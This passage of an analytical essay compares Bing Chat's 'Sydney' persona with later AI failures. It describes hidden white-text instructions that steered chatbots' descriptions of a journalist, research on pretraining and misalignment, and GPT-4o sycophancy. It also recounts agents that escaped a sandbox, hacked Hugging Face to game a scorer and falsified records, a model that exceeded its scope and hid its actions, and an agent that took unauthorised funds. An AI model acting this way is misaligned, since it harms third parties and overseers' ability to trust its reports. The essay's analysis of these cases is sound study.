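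Roose then tried to improve his reputation. On expert advice, he added instructions to his website for AI models to describe him favourably, in white text that human visitors couldn't see. Within days, chatbots were praising him and leaving out the earlier negative coverage unless someone asked about it. He acknowledged that this could have been a coincidence. As a check, he had also hidden the claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated this but labelled it as humorous and untrue, so it had evidently read the hidden text.

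This experiment tested a different mechanism from the one in Roose's theory. Editing a web page doesn't change a finished model's parameters, and developers don't train a new model within days, so if the white text caused the improvement, it did so through web search. Search could also explain the earlier hostile descriptions, because a chatbot that looked up Roose's name in 2024 would have found plenty of articles about Sydney. To find out what training contributed, Roose would have had to ask the same models with search turned off. The Llama demonstration is better evidence about training, but the user in that case had asked for Sydney.

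### A corpus of fables by Sydney

*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) presents a much larger set of texts, collected under controlled conditions. The researchers, from Charles University in Prague, had language models write fairy tales as their default persona and as two versions of Sydney. Each request was for a very long tale for the user's child, about two animals and with a hidden meaning. The 21 possible pairs were drawn from seven animals, including an octopus, a shark and a hedgehog. The six topics included "your situation", the coexistence of humans and AI, and the ideal relationship between two AIs.

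| Persona | System prompt | Reported features |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Classic Sydney | The original Bing prompt | Shorter texts from every model; many refusals from some; often explains the hidden meaning at the end |
| Memetic Sydney | "You are Sydney" | At least some repeated phrasing like Bing Chat's |

Each model received 378 requests, one for each combination of three personas, six topics and 21 pairs. The paper reports twelve models and 4,536 texts, about six million words, but lists only eleven models: five from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), three of Anthropic's Claude models, DeepSeek-v3, a Gemini model and the assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B. The Gemini entry is labelled 2.5 Pro but has the identifier for 1.5 Pro. These discrepancies make it worth checking the published files before comparing models.

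Milička and Bednářová don't claim that Classic Sydney is the original. The early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft used is no longer available, and newer models respond differently to the same rules. With the Bing prompt, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the fable anyway. Yet Claude 3 Opus played Sydney freely in other cases. For some models, then, Sydney's name produced the character more reliably than a page of Microsoft's rules.

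Bing Chat often wrote strings of short, nearly identical sentences, and Milička and Bednářová think a badly chosen sampling method probably caused this. They found the same pattern in a fable that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote as Memetic Sydney, although newer models no longer have the sampling problem. In the fable, a turtle and a hedgehog confess their weaknesses to each other in parallel lists ("I'm confused. I'm afraid. I made a mistake."). If the newer model learned this pattern from published conversations, it reproduced as part of a personality what may have begun as a technical fault.

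One passage can't establish that, because children's stories are full of repetition and Milička and Bednářová do not report how often the default persona wrote in the same way. They say that they are not offering a full stylistic analysis. They mainly measured text lengths and refusals, and did not measure hostility. They leave most of the interesting comparisons to others, including whether either Sydney acts more independently than the default persona.

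A collection like this shows what a given model writes under a given prompt, and readers can compare personas because the requests stay the same. The researchers asked for Sydney in two thirds of the requests, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often people would encounter Sydney in ordinary use. The fables are also not statements of a model's opinions. The researchers noticed that AI often appears in the stories as an octopus, sometimes named Loom, but a story about an octopus that longs for the open sea may draw more on other stories about captive animals than on the model's own circumstances.

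The corpus also leaves some doubt about where Memetic Sydney came from. Sydney is a common first name and a large city, so "You are Sydney" could change a model's writing even if its training data contained nothing about Bing Chat. A fourth condition with an unrelated name, such as "You are Margaret", would have separated the effect of the persona from the effect of being given any name. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 provide a partial substitute, because Milička and Bednářová describe only the other models as trained after Sydney became famous. If the newer models showed Sydney's habits when given the name and those two did not, that would be fairly strong evidence that the newer models learned the habits from the coverage.

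### Copilot in February 2024

Imitating Sydney on request is very different from treating an ordinary user the way Sydney treated the man who wanted to see *Avatar*. In February 2024, a year after the launch, many people thought Copilot had done the latter, and several widely read posts said that Sydney was back. Users were sharing prompts that made Copilot threaten them or encourage suicide. In some of these conversations, it called itself SupremacyAGI and demanded worship.

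Microsoft replied that the responses came from deliberate attempts to bypass its safety filters and were "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". People did circulate special prompts, which supports the first claim. The fault still matters, because a distressed person could write such a prompt without meaning to test anything.

The resemblance to Sydney is weak evidence that Copilot had learned from the coverage. The SupremacyAGI persona had a different name, and its messages demanded worship rather than seeking love as Sydney's had. Machines that demand obedience are also common in fiction. Branwen says only that Copilot's behaviour was "possibly" a result of the Sydney chats. Some users also believed that one of Copilot's modes still ran the model from 2023. If so, the old tendency might have persisted in that model without any influence from the coverage.

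Branwen expected this sort of uncertainty to continue. He predicted that fine-tuned models from the leading companies would contain strong versions of Sydney, but that bringing them out would take such elaborate prompts that "everyone will dismiss it" as a product of the prompt. They would often be right, because an elaborate prompt can supply the whole character. A better test would be to give the same prompt to two models that differ only in whether their training data included text about Sydney.

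### Does text about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

No published experiment has removed only the Sydney coverage from a model's training data, but one has varied text about AI in general. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the hypothesis that a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly will predict that an AI assistant behaves badly. Because the model produces the assistant's lines by prediction, it would then behave badly itself. This would be much more serious than imitation because it could happen without a user mentioning Sydney or asking for a villain.

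In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same kind of text, filtered to remove most discussion of AI, as well as evil machines from fiction such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on unfiltered text with about 1 per cent synthetic documents added. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems choosing harmful actions, and the other's showed them choosing good ones. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, science fiction and other kinds of text.

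The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The prompt described the model only as an AI assistant. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks, so the textbook scenarios test whether an effect spreads to new situations.

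| Training text | Harmful choice, article scenarios | Harmful choice, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI reduced harmful choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, which supports the hypothesis. But the filter flagged more than 9 per cent of the main training data, including good news about AI, so the result does not show that stories of misbehaviour caused the whole difference.

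Adding stories of misaligned AI, the more direct test, raised harmful choices by only six points in the scenarios that the stories covered and not at all in the others. The model then chose the harmful option 51 per cent of the time, which is too close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options to show that it leaned towards harm overall. Adding stories of aligned AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios. Many of these stories describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it, which news stories about Sydney hardly ever did.

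These were base models, and when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four in the same way, the model with the added bad stories ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The benefit of the good stories lasted through fine-tuning. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on them chose harmful actions 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. However, when the researchers added the bad stories only towards the end of the base model's training, some of the increase in harmful choices survived fine-tuning.

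The models were small, about a sixtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and training cost too much for Tice and colleagues to repeat the runs and see how much the results varied by chance. Their scenarios concern deception and the pursuit of power, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of whether a model would insult a customer. Choosing between two written options is also very different from holding a conversation. Chen and Bruce W. (2026) encountered that difference in *Alignment Forecasting*, when they filtered fine-tuning data for examples likely to cause misalignment. The resulting models usually did better on a multiple-choice test, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

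Research at Anthropic gives this idea some further support. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on their training tasks could become misaligned more broadly, as in other cases of emergent misalignment. Documents that broke the association between this cheating and bad behaviour removed the broader misalignment. What a model has read about a kind of behaviour can therefore change what it learns from behaving that way. However, Tice and colleagues found that their stories of aligned AI gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

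There was probably too little Sydney coverage to do much damage by itself. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of text about misaligned AI to the main training data, roughly the length of 400,000 copies of Roose's transcript, and the effect on the base model was modest. The articles may have slightly influenced how models predict an AI assistant will behave, along with decades of science fiction and a growing literature on AI risk. These results suggest that developers worried about that influence would do more good by adding examples of well-behaved AI than by deleting the reports about Sydney.

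## How later alignment failures compare with the popular picture

Someone who had learned about misalignment from the Sydney headlines would watch for a hostile tone, a confession of forbidden wishes, and a hidden name. Three later failures at OpenAI are a fair test of those signs, because the company acknowledged each system's unwanted behavior.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost all of its users' ideas, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. According to *Sycophancy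 in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so the fault could reach far more people than Bing Chat's preview had.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

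A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose training gives each reply the score

$$R = (1-w)\,Q + w\,T,$$

where $Q$ is a rating of the reply's quality, $T$ is the share of users who would give it a thumbs-up, and $w$ is the weight of user feedback. Someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank reply has $Q = 0.8$ and $T = 0.5$, and a flattering one has $Q = 0.4$ and $T = 0.9$. The frank reply then scores $0.8 - 0.3w$ and the flattering one $0.4 + 0.5w$, so training favours flattery as soon as $w$ is above 0.5. The numbers are invented, but nobody in the example has asked for a flatterer.

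The model showed none of the signs seen in Sydney. Its tone was warm, it had no secret name, and it made no confessions. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt, much as Kevin Liu had with Bing Chat. Fortune (2025) reports that he compared it with the prompt OpenAI used after the rollback, to find the wording that might have caused the flattery. Much of the press, by contrast, had treated Bing Chat's prompt as a way to understand its personality.

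A hostile tone would have made this failure easier to catch. The man who asked about *Avatar* knew within minutes that something was wrong with Bing Chat, but a man who is told that his business plan is brilliant may never realize that anything is wrong. He may even press the thumbs-up button, which rewards the flattery. Before launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

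Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model's flattery went against the section on sycophancy in the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, so the model was misaligned in the loose sense. Adler's claim about goals goes further. It has more support than the same claim about Sydney, because the flattery appeared in many separate conversations with people who had not asked for it. Still, a model with a habit of praising people would produce the same replies as one trying to win their approval, and nothing OpenAI published shows which explanation is correct.

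### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many of them found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

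On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which it had carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report counts roughly 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

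The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. They believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the data, so they tried to find out how it worked. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for this reason, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

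Bing Chat threatened to hack people but had no means of doing it, whereas the OpenAI agents did hack a company. The messages that OpenAI and METR quote are about getting the work done. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that the model "wanted to do well on an exam".

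The records do contain something like a confession. In its chain of thought, the reasoning these models write out as they work, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, then carried on because it might lead to a solution. This is better evidence about the system than Sydney's speech about its shadow self, because nobody had asked the agent for its darkest wishes and the agents went on to do what they had been writing about. But a member of the public would never have seen this text, and OpenAI's automatic monitors for it were not running on these tests.

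The agents also had names. The one that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and the others needed a label like that to know whom to answer. The name would look as sinister in a headline as "Sydney" did, and readers would learn just as little from it.

Other details fit badly with the idea of one hidden self. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". Context also affected behavior, as it had with Bing Chat. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the system prompt and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

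Even so, this case comes much closer than Sydney to misalignment in the strict sense. The agents pursued an aim over many steps and changed course when something got in the way. Early in July, for example, OpenAI repaired a system that the agents had been misusing. The repair happened to wipe their earlier message board, and by 8 July they had built another. The case is not a pure example, because OpenAI had given them the goal of passing the test. But it had not intended their methods, or intended some agents to drop their own tasks to work for the group. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways.

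The suspicion that a system was hiding its tracks was probably wrong about Bing Chat but partly right about the OpenAI agents, which did work on falsifying the records of their own actions. They were trying to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That is only partly reassuring, because people who investigate such incidents rely on the same kind of records.

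The investigation was limited to three people working for six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", so the figures are estimates. The finding about motive depends on text the models wrote. But the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and could compare what a model wrote with what it did next, which nobody has been able to do for Sydney.

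### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Most of the details come from a Wall Street Journal report that other outlets repeated. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, and that it used outside tools when this was unsafe.

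The same model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", where a model stops before the task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Suppose a user asks an agent to draft a complaint to a supplier, and the agent also sends it and cancels the order. The agent has been persistent, but the user only authorised the draft. OpenAI had not yet found out what had made the new model worse at staying within limits.

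A reader looking for another Sydney would not have found one in these reports, which describe no threats, outbursts or secret identities. A reader who relied on the model to confess would have been misled, because part of the fault was that it did not always disclose what it had done.

Another case, which OpenAI disclosed that autumn, shows how undramatic an alignment failure can look. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an internal model that needed some test cryptocurrency, which has no real value, and took it from an account it had no permission to use. The model briefly considered whether this was ethical and decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Its final report left out where the currency had come from, so anyone who read only the report would have seen a completed task. The incident occurred on 26 June, and OpenAI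 discovered it on 25 September.

The press still portrayed Astra as a character. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) had some basis for its headline, because the Journal had reported that OpenAI found more "deceptive" behaviour in Astra than in the previous model. But lying requires intent, and an agent can report a check it never ran just because such reports usually mention one. Astra is for now the least well documented of the three cases, and the accounts from Rai, Mint and Digital Trends don't give the examples or rates that would help settle whether it intended to deceive.

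| Case | Hostile tone | Confession | Hidden name | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Yes | Mostly when users asked for one | Yes, Microsoft's code name | Testers published their conversations |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | No, it flattered | No | No | Users complained, and OpenAI monitored the release |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Not in the messages quoted | Only in working notes | Labels the agents chose | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
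| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | None reported | No, it left things out | No | OpenAI tested it before release |

### What did carry over from 2023

In March 2023, *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggested that Bing Chat had learned "parts of what it needed to learn, but not all of it". For instance, it had learned to be polite, so it ended its threats with smiling emojis. This description fits later failures much better than the popular picture of a hidden self. GPT-4o had learned to be agreeable but not when to disagree, and the agents in the ExploitGym tests had learned to persist but not when to stop. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

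The most useful precedent in Roose's transcript was probably Bing Chat's refusal to drop the subject of love, which the headlines ignored. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), updated on 24 October, includes a similar failure with much higher stakes. While the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a simulated network, the model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving harmful code. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". People who remembered Sydney for ignoring Roose's requests would have been much better prepared to recognise this problem than those who remembered it for saying it wanted to be alive.

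The same timeline includes an incident that oddly resembles Bing Chat's threat to report von Hagen to the authorities and its claim that O'Brien was linked to a murder. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It did this while thinking up and carrying out example tasks for randomly chosen web pages, as instructed, not out of hostility. The tip went to spam and never reached an officer, but it shows that a model in 2026 can contact the police by accident, while Bing Chat could only threaten to.

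Bing Chat had surprised its makers, and two of the three later cases surprised OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because trial users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In late May, before the Hugging Face attack, one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company failed to act on. The November 2022 complaint about Sydney had gone unheeded in much the same way.

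Astra is the exception, because OpenAI found the fault while it could still cancel the release. The company was still discovering what its other models had done. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman said on 6 October that more disclosures would follow, though none as severe as those already public.

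Pressure to release is harder to establish in the later cases. With Bing Chat, Microsoft was trying to get ahead of Google. In its account of the GPT-4o decision, OpenAI mentions users' approval but not competitors. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research, so a launch date can't directly explain the attack. The best evidence comes from David Robinson, who led the work on the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's products and then resigned. MK.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026) summarises, from The Guardian, an essay in which he wrote that the company lurches from one launch to the next and cannot give safety the care it needs. He considered incidents like the Hugging Face attack typical of the industry, given how fast people work. Robinson was in a good position to judge, but this is one former employee's view of a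 culture. OpenAI also did give up a launch date for Astra, though that was after two months of bad publicity, when releasing a model with known faults would have been unusually damaging.

### Did Sydney prepare the public?

A defender of the 2023 coverage could accept all of this and still agree with Alex Petropoulos, who welcomed Bing Chat's bad behaviour as a warning. On this view, people who had read about it were more willing to believe that an AI system could escape its makers' control, even if they were wrong about how.

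Some evidence from the time supports this. In February 2023 thezvi wrote that a number of people who had not "freaked out" about AI before were now doing so. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky asked whether Bing Chat's behaviour was a first sign of the risks he had been warning about, and answered "yes and no". Stuart Russell later cited Roose's conversation to the Senate. These examples show that the story reached people and started arguments, but not how those people reacted to anything three years later. thezvi was also describing only the part of the internet he followed.

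People remembered Sydney, at least for a while. Two years later, Siegler expected readers of *Early Provocative AI Chatbots, Revisited* to recall it as "the bot that tried to get" Roose to leave his wife. When GPT-4o began flattering people a few months after that, Willison (2025) heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. Perhaps editors had learned from Sydney that a chatbot's personality could be news, although a fault in a product with 500 million weekly users would have attracted coverage anyway.

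By the autumn of 2026, press coverage of AI failures seems to have stopped mentioning Sydney. The Associated Press began its timeline with the attack on Hugging Face, which Tom's Guide called "one of the first instances" of AI agents going rogue. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) used Skynet, rather than Bing Chat, as a comparison that readers would know. Even Roose did not bring up Sydney in *Kevin Roose on AI*, a CBS News interview about his new book on the race to build advanced AI. He said he had become more optimistic because so many people were now debating the risks, and he spoke of a time when only "a bunch of weirdos in the Bay Area" took them seriously. That time included the months after his column. If the column had prepared the public, he would have had good reason to mention it.

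Sydney could have influenced readers without anyone mentioning it. A reader who started following AI because of Roose's column might have understood the Hugging Face reports better without thinking of Bing Chat. Testing this would require surveying the same people from before February 2023 onwards and separating Sydney's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had made AI a daily topic two months earlier.

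Explanations for general readers had improved by 2026. None of the seven early retellings of Roose's conversation used the word "alignment", whereas Tom's Guide later explained that misaligned behaviour "essentially means AI systems pursuing a goal in ways their creators never intended". But press coverage still tended to present AI systems as characters. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objected that "rogue" was an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suited headlines and hid the important issues. The Associated Press mentioned concerns that bots could break away and "work toward their own agenda". Roose said that we now face "very intelligent, charming sociopaths". His phrase allows for flattery and concealment, which the headlines about a lovesick Sydney did not, but it still encourages people to judge a system by the sort of person it resembles.

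People who are ready to suspect AI can also blame it wrongly. In November 2026, separate failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, although Mullin himself was 98 per cent certain they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary causes for three of the failures: a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.
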